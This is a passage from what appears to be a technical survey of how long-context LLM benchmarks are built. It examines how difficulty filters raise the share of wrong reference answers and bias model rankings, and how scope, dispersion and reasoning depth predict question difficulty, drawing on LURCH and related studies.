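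Whether a person or a language model wrote the questions also affected the ranking. On the basic CondaQA questions, GPT-4o came last of the five models on the human-written version and first on the generated one. The samples were small, so some of this change may be chance.

The five models that drafted items for LongBench Pro ranked first through fourth and sixth among the 46 models tested. This is weak evidence of bias, because Chen and colleagues picked strong models to do the drafting. The difficulty labels put the same five models at a disadvantage. The hardest category contains the items that at most one of them got right, so their scores there are low by definition. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the five, scored 69.9 on the whole benchmark, compared with 67.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drafted none of the items. In the hardest category, Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly ahead, 47.4 to 47.1.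 The way the category was chosen could explain this reversal.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with earlier models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models in turn to remove easy items from four datasets. Filtering with stronger models lowered all the models' scores, but the models' ranking depended on which one was used as the filter, and a model did especially badly on items filtered with a version of itself. The filters also tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed.

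### How wrong reference answers survive

To make a benchmark harder, a builder may keep only the questions that a model fails. This filter also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a correct answer to one of them is marked as a failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions (5%) have wrong reference answers, and the model correctly answers 80% of the other 950, leaving 190 of them after filtering. If the model fails all 50 faulty questions, they make up 21% of the 240 that remain, and a reader who answers every question correctly would score only 79%.

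Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

share wrong after filtering = share wrong before × (share of wrong items kept / share of all items kept)

In the example, this is 0.05 × (1 / 0.24), or about 0.21. A better model makes the problem worse. If it answers 95% of the sound items correctly, only about 48 of them remain, and just over half the benchmark is faulty.

The rule for combining several models also matters. LongBench v2 keeps an item if at least one of three models fails it. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ELAIPBENCH*, a set of questions about AI research papers, require all three of their filter models to fail. The table applies different rules to the same 1,000 drafts, with models that are each right on 80% of the sound items and make their mistakes independently:

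| An item stays if | Sound items kept, of 950 | Share of kept items with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One model is tested and fails | 190 | 21% |
| At least one of five fails | 639 | 7% |
| At least one of three fails | 464 | 10% |
| All three fail | 8 | 87% |

Real models often fail the same items, which brings these figures closer together. If they failed exactly the same ones, every rule would give 21%.

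Guo measured the effect on photographs, using a standard set of 50,000 images that people had relabelled twice. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those images were correctly labelled pictures of a single type of object, the kind a difficulty filter should find. The percentages for texts could be quite different, but the same formula applies.

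A closed-book filter has a milder form of the same side effect, because a model seldom gives a wrong reference answer from memory.

### ELAIPBench's hard half

Dai and colleagues collected 403 questions about 137 papers. After the three filter models had failed a question, an evidence verifier tried to answer it from the excerpts the writer had supplied. The question passed only if this person reached the writer's answer. An answer verifier then tried to answer it from the paper, without the excerpts. The question counted as easy if this person answered correctly within 20 minutes, moderate if they answered correctly but more slowly, and hard if they answered incorrectly.

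Writers received a bonus of 60 yuan for a hard question, 30 for a moderate one and nothing for an easy one. The bonus encouraged difficult questions, but writers could also earn it for a question with a wrong or debatable answer if the evidence verifier agreed with that answer.

Here are the results for three of the models, and for the answer verifiers:

| Who answered | Easy (85) | Moderate (109) | Hard (209) |
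|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 74.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.9% | 78.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| Answer verifiers | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The verifiers' scores follow from the definitions of the three groups, but the models' scores on the hard questions are strangely low. Most of the questions have two or three right options out of four. A random guess is right 10% of the time on these, because there are ten possible answers, and 25% of the time on questions with one right option. Guessing should therefore get at least 20 of the 209 hard questions right, but in 21 tests of different models and prompts, no model got more than two right.

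If the questions were merely hard, models would still guess some of them correctly. Models that score this far below chance must be consistently choosing something other than the reference answer. The wrong options may be extremely convincing, or many of the reference answers may be wrong. The evidence verifiers agreed with the reference answers, which is some support for those answers, but the verifiers worked from excerpts that the writer had selected for each option. A new reader with only the paper and the question would provide a more independent check. Until someone does this, the low scores are weak evidence for Dai and colleagues' conclusion that models are far from understanding academic papers.

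Dai and colleagues report that human experts got 48.1% right within 20 minutes, but the experts got 21% right in that time. The 48.1% is the share of easy and moderate questions together, and by the paper's own definition the moderate ones took longer than 20 minutes.

### Selecting against one search tool

A filter can also make one kind of system look worse than it is. *HMARS* used questions written by GPT-5.1 and kept a question only if a standard search tool found at most half of the chunks that GPT-5.1 had listed as evidence. The tool could return as many chunks as were listed, and on average it found 34% of the listed ones. The paper then compared its memory system, also called HMARS, with systems that use the same search tool. HMARS instead has small models look at every part of the document.

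These are the results on the 195 questions, with GPT-5.1 giving the final answer each time:

| System | Listed chunks found | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool, 10 chunks | 33.1% | 63% |
| Search tool, 20 chunks | 57.2% | 76% |
| HMARS | 99.4% | 80% |

The test includes only questions that the search tool failed on, so the tool's low recall can't show how often such tools fail on ordinary questions. The paper treats this low recall as an explanation for HMARS's lead, but the lead would probably be smaller on an unfiltered set of questions.

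With 20 chunks, the search tool came within about 3 points of HMARS even though it missed more than 40% of the listed evidence, so many of the questions evidently don't need everything on GPT-5.1's list. The filter may even favour faulty lists. If GPT-5.1 lists an irrelevant chunk, the search tool will correctly leave it out, which lowers the tool's recall and makes the filter more likely to keep the question. Models do tend to list too much, as *XL-DocBench* found when its experts marked far fewer pages than a model had proposed.

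### Checks that help

Independent reviewers can undo much of the harm from a difficulty filter. In the example with 1,000 drafts, reviewers who catch 40 of the 50 faulty items leave 200 items, 5% of them faulty, which is the same rate as in the original drafts. But they have to review the items that survive the filter, because a sample of the original drafts would give an error rate of 5% when the rate among the surviving items is 21%.

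In one case from Guo's results, human selection seems to have reduced labelling errors. ImageNet-A, another image benchmark, consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong and that people then picked out as clear. When Guo applied only the classifier step to the relabelled images, 24% of those that remained had wrong labels. In a sample of the finished ImageNet-A, one annotator found wrong labels on about 10%. The two figures come from different photographs, so human selection may not explain the whole difference.

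Reviewers should answer each question before they see the reference answer, as in LongBench v2. If a reviewer disagrees with the reference answer, or if every model fails the item, someone else should check the item before it gets a label such as "hard".

Builders can avoid some of the bias in rankings by keeping the models they want to compare out of the benchmark's construction, as AA-LCR's builders did. Where that isn't practical, they can report results separately for models that neither drafted nor filtered any questions, although a newer version of a drafting model may still have similar tendencies. If they filter questions with a search tool, they can also publish results on the rejected questions.

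Finally, builders should publish the number of initial drafts and how many each filter removed, so that readers can work out how much the filters could have raised the error rate. For ELAIPBench, 67% of the questions failed the test with the three models at the first attempt. If 5% of the first drafts had wrong answers and all of those passed, about 15% of the questions that reached the evidence verifiers would have had wrong answers. The verifiers initially failed to reach the writer's answer on 38% of the questions, so the evidence check had many problems to correct.

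## Which properties of a question predict how hard it is?

A difficulty filter picks out questions that models fail, but it doesn't explain why they fail. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) argues that text length is too crude an explanation and proposes two other properties. Scope is the minimum amount of information needed to answer the question, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find.

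Their examples are questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because one easily found sentence answers it. A question about how many syllables the article contains has very large scope but low dispersion, because syllables are easy to find. A question about whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy has higher dispersion, because the reader needs facts from two places. A question about what makes the city prominent in the world has large scope and high dispersion.

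Besides distance, dispersion in this sense also depends on wording and repetition, so information is more dispersed if the text words it obscurely or states it only once. NoLiMa's hidden information is a single sentence, but it would count as fairly dispersed because it shares almost no words with the question. Goldman and colleagues placed existing benchmarks on a chart of the two properties and found few that were high on both. They called the placement subjective and gave no formula for either property.

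### Counting the chunks a question needs

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, put a number on scope. They cut a text into chunks of up to 512 tokens and had GPT-4o judge whether a reader might need each chunk to answer the question. They call the result information coverage:

coverage = chunks judged necessary / all chunks

The novel with the anonymous letters has about 196 chunks. If GPT-4o marks only the two that contain the typewriter passages, coverage is about 1%. Lee and colleagues report average coverage of 14.4% for Loong, 16.5% for ∞Bench and 35.4% for L-Eval, compared with 91.0% for their own benchmark. Loong's low figure is compatible with its aim of making every document matter, because a question can need only one number from each of 11 reports.

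GPT-4o judges each chunk separately, which works badly for multi-hop questions. The passage where a delivery boy types a label on Odile's typewriter mentions neither the mayor nor the letters, so GPT-4o might well mark it unnecessary. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Lee and colleagues achieve high coverage with tasks such as listing every character in a book or summarising every section. GPT-4o mini did worse on these than on ordinary questions about the same texts, and they conclude that coverage is a key factor in performance. But the tasks also require much longer answers, and models often repeated themselves when listing names. By one measure, 90.9% of GPT-4o's output was repetition. Low scores may therefore reflect difficulty in writing a long answer rather than in understanding the book. Builders who only want a rough label could follow Chen and colleagues, who mark each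 LongBench Pro task as needing either the full context or part of it.

### Calculating scope, dispersion and depth

Qin and colleagues calculate scope and dispersion from the positions of the evidence. They use the two measures in LURCH, a benchmark that they assembled from existing ones:

scope = evidence tokens / all tokens

dispersion = non-evidence tokens between the first and last evidence passage / all non-evidence tokens

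Suppose a 100,000-token text has evidence at tokens 10,000 to 10,199 and 60,000 to 60,299. The passages have 200 and 300 tokens, so scope is 500/100,000, or 0.5%. The stretch from the start of the first passage to the end of the second has 50,300 tokens, of which 49,800 are not evidence. The whole text has 99,500 such tokens, so dispersion is 49,800/99,500, or about 0.50. Dispersion ranges from 0, when the evidence is a single block, to 1, when it reaches from the first token to the last.

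Dispersion depends only on the outermost passages, so two sentences at opposite ends of a book have a dispersion of 1, as do 50 sentences spread evenly through it. Scope is a share of the text, so padding an item to twice its length halves its scope.

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. One LURCH question is which of two films came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*. A reader has to look up both years and then compare them. Neither look-up depends on the other, so the longest chain is one look-up followed by the comparison, which gives a depth of 2. Comparing 40 films would also have a depth of 2, because Qin and colleagues count a comparison of any number of items as one step. Depth therefore misses much of what makes SciTrek's counting questions hard.

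### How LURCH was put together

Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 items from 26 sources. They kept English items with 32,000 to 256,000 tokens of naturally occurring text, dropped sources that mainly ask for single facts, and removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the text. After further checks, 6,550 items from 17 sources remained. DocFinQA, HotpotQA and SciTrek supply 71% of these items.

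Some sources already had evidence labels. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro collected passages that might help, and the researchers expanded each one to its full paragraph or table. Gemini 3.7 Flash then tried to answer each question from this evidence alone, and the researchers kept an item only if the model answered correctly in all three attempts. The same model wrote out the reasoning steps for every item, using the question, the correct answer and the evidence.

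The median scope is 0.66%, or 660 tokens in a 100,000-token text. Only 11% of the items have all their evidence in one block, and 65% have a depth of at least 2.

### The effects are real but small

Four models answered each question three times. Qin and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from length, scope, dispersion and depth, with a separate baseline for each source and each AI model. The table gives the predicted change in score, in points out of 100, when one property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source and the others stay the same:

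| Property | All 17 sources | Nine sources where depth varies enough |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | −2.12 |
| Scope | −2.14 | −2.72 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −0.77 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −3.02 |

In the other eight sources, the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same, so these sources add nothing to the average for depth. Where depth varies, it has the largest effect of the four.

There is strong evidence that performance falls as each of the three new properties rises, but the effects are small. A typical rise in scope lowers the models' average score from about 85% to about 83%. In the paper's summary, all three properties are nevertheless described as strongly negatively correlated with performance.

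When length rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile, performance falls by 2.01 points if the evidence is highly dispersed and by 1.13 points if dispersion is low. The difference of 0.88 points is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.45. The summary also says that performance degrades "sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed, which overstates a two-point loss.

The statistical model estimates the effect of length with scope held fixed, so the evidence has to grow with the text, for example from 500 tokens in 100,000 to 1,000 in 200,000. The length effect is therefore also not an estimate of the effect of padding, which would leave the evidence at 500 tokens and halve the scope. For padding, the model would predict a loss from the extra length and a gain from the smaller scope that offsets some or all of that loss.

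The paper also concludes that moderately high values on all three properties make a question harder than an extreme value on one. Scores on the 164 questions with moderately high values were 5.4 points below the average for their source and model, compared with 2.8 points below for the 345 questions with a single extreme value. The evidence for this difference is weak because the 95% intervals overlap widely (1.3 to 9.6 points and 0.2 to 5.4). Questions with both high dispersion and great depth had the lowest scores, 8.0 points below average, but 62% of them come from SciTrek. Without SciTrek, the gap was only 2.3 points.

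### Knowing the source helps more

Qin and colleagues also tested how well each kind of information predicts scores on questions left out of the fitting. They measured the error with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, and compared it with the error from predicting the same average score every time:

| Information used | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.60% |
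| Length, scope, dispersion and depth | 0.74% |
| Source | 4.51% |
| Source, AI model and length | 5.83% |
| Source, AI model, length, scope, dispersion and depth | 6.38% |

Knowing which source a question comes from reduces the prediction error about six times as much as knowing its length, scope, dispersion and depth. Sources differ in subject, answer format and scoring. A multiple-choice question about a novel and a calculation from a company report may have the same scope, dispersion and depth but very different scores. These three properties improve predictions more once the source is known, so they are better suited to comparing questions within one benchmark than to comparing benchmarks.

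### What the measures may miss

Depth could have a larger effect than these results suggest. For sources without their own labels, the evidence-only filter removed every item that Gemini 3.7 Flash couldn't reliably solve when given the evidence, and those items have the hardest reasoning. A fairly small, fast model can reason through the deep questions that passed the filter, so they provide little information about questions that are hard because of their reasoning.

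Depth is also hard to measure. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrote out the reasoning steps for the same items, its depth matched Gemini 3.7 Flash's on 65.6% of them. Two people reviewed 20 items where the two depths differed, and one of them judged both versions acceptable for 18. Many questions may have no single correct depth. Random errors in a measurement usually make its effect look smaller, which is another reason to suspect that the effect of depth is underestimated.

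The instructions for measuring scope told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include even passages only slightly related to the question. A question can therefore have a high scope because it needs a lot of text, or because the document contains a lot of text that looks relevant. Such distractors could also explain why scores drop as scope rises.

The effect of scope also differed between models. Three of the four did worse as scope rose, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 1.55 points (95% interval 0.42 to 2.68). One possible reason is that more relevant text can make a question easier. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) varied only the amount of relevant text, keeping the question and the distractors the same. On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 48% right when the relevant text was just long enough to give the answer, 62% with some supporting material and 73% with more. With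 no distractors, it got 96% with either the shortest or the longest version.

The added text in this experiment was helpful but not necessary, and it made the answer easier to notice. Adding necessary text makes a question harder, because each further fact is one more that a model can miss. LURCH's scope includes whole paragraphs and tables, so it mixes necessary text with text that is only helpful. Bianchi and colleagues also let the evidence's share of the text grow with its size, so either the size or the share could explain their result.

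### Distance, position and look-alikes

The distance between pieces of evidence may itself do little harm, although Feng and colleagues also name widely dispersed evidence as a main source of difficulty in DocScope. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave small open models 18 documents and questions that needed two of them. When both documents were in the same third of the context, moving them from one to five places apart typically changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points. Moving both to a different third changed it much more. On MuSiQue questions, Ministral-8B got 29.7% right when both were at the beginning, 18.7% when both were in the middle and 21.5% when there was one in each. The last figure is below the average of the other two, about 24.2%, so one badly placed document lowered accuracy by more than half as much as two did.

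This could explain why dispersion predicts lower scores. Suppose a model reads one third of a text poorly. Two adjacent passages both fall in that third with a probability of 1/3. If the passages are placed independently, the probability that at least one of them falls there is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9

or 56%. Dispersed questions would then be harder even if distance had no effect of its own.

An older experiment is harder to explain this way. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) spread ten relevant pieces over a text of fixed length at 16 levels of spacing. In tasks that mainly required finding the pieces, scores fell steeply with the first small gaps and more slowly after that. Small gaps barely change which part of the text the pieces are in, so the models may have benefited from the ten pieces forming one conspicuous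 block. However, *Needle Threading* (2024) found that clustering made no difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Sequences that closely resemble the answer can matter far more to difficulty than any of LURCH's properties. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, had models search about 26,000 random words for five consecutive ones in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found them 97% of the time. The researchers then added eight sequences that each had one pair of words out of order. When these were scattered through the list, the model found the right sequence 1% of the time. When the same eight were placed near the right one, it found it 98% of the time. The evidence is five adjacent words in every version, so scope and dispersion can't explain the difference.

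The task is artificial, and models failed mostly because they reached the limit of 16,000 output tokens. In word lists taken from real documents, the scattered decoys lowered Opus's score only from 61% to 49%.

Jain and Velingker also found that a question can require more reading than its evidence labels record. In an easier version of the task, they asked for all matching sequences instead of any one, although the list still contained only one match. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%. The evidence is still one sequence, but a model has to check the entire list to be sure there is no second match. Unanswerable questions and questions about the highest value in a set of reports also require a model to check everything.

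### An experiment that would settle the cause

LURCH's results are observational. Its deep or dispersed questions also differ from the others in subject, wording and distractors, and the statistical model can't adjust for unmeasured properties. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning the same.

Existing studies have done parts of such an experiment. Du and colleagues varied only the length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) keeps the length and the evidence's position fixed and changes only the surrounding text. Xia built 3,200 items, with five versions of each combination of four lengths, ten positions, four kinds of distractor and four types of reasoning. None of these designs varies scope, dispersion and depth separately.

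A builder could do so with invented staff records, because their order doesn't matter and no model can remember them:

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Four needed records are side by side or far apart | Question, records and total length |
| Scope | The question asks who is the oldest of 4 people or of 40 | Total length, distance from first to last needed record, and depth |
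| Depth | The question asks who is the oldest of four people, or follows a chain from one person through three managers to a birth year | Number of needed records, their positions and total length |

To test the effect of dispersion, the builder would rotate the records through every part of the text, then compare each spread-out item with a version that places all four records together at whichever of their four positions gives the lowest score. If the scores match, position explains the effect, and the distance between records adds no difficulty.

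To vary scope or depth, the builder has to change the question too, so they would also run every version with only the records needed to answer it. Suppose that going from 4 people to 40 lowers scores by 20 points with the full text and by 18 points with the records alone. The long text then accounts for only 2 of the 20 points, and the rest comes from having more ages to compare. The builder would have to keep the items that models fail in this evidence-only run, because removing them would hide the effect of depth.

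Experiments with invented records would show clearly what makes a question hard, but the results might not apply to novels. Shuffling the chapters of a novel changes its story, and its clues often depend on what the reader has already learned.
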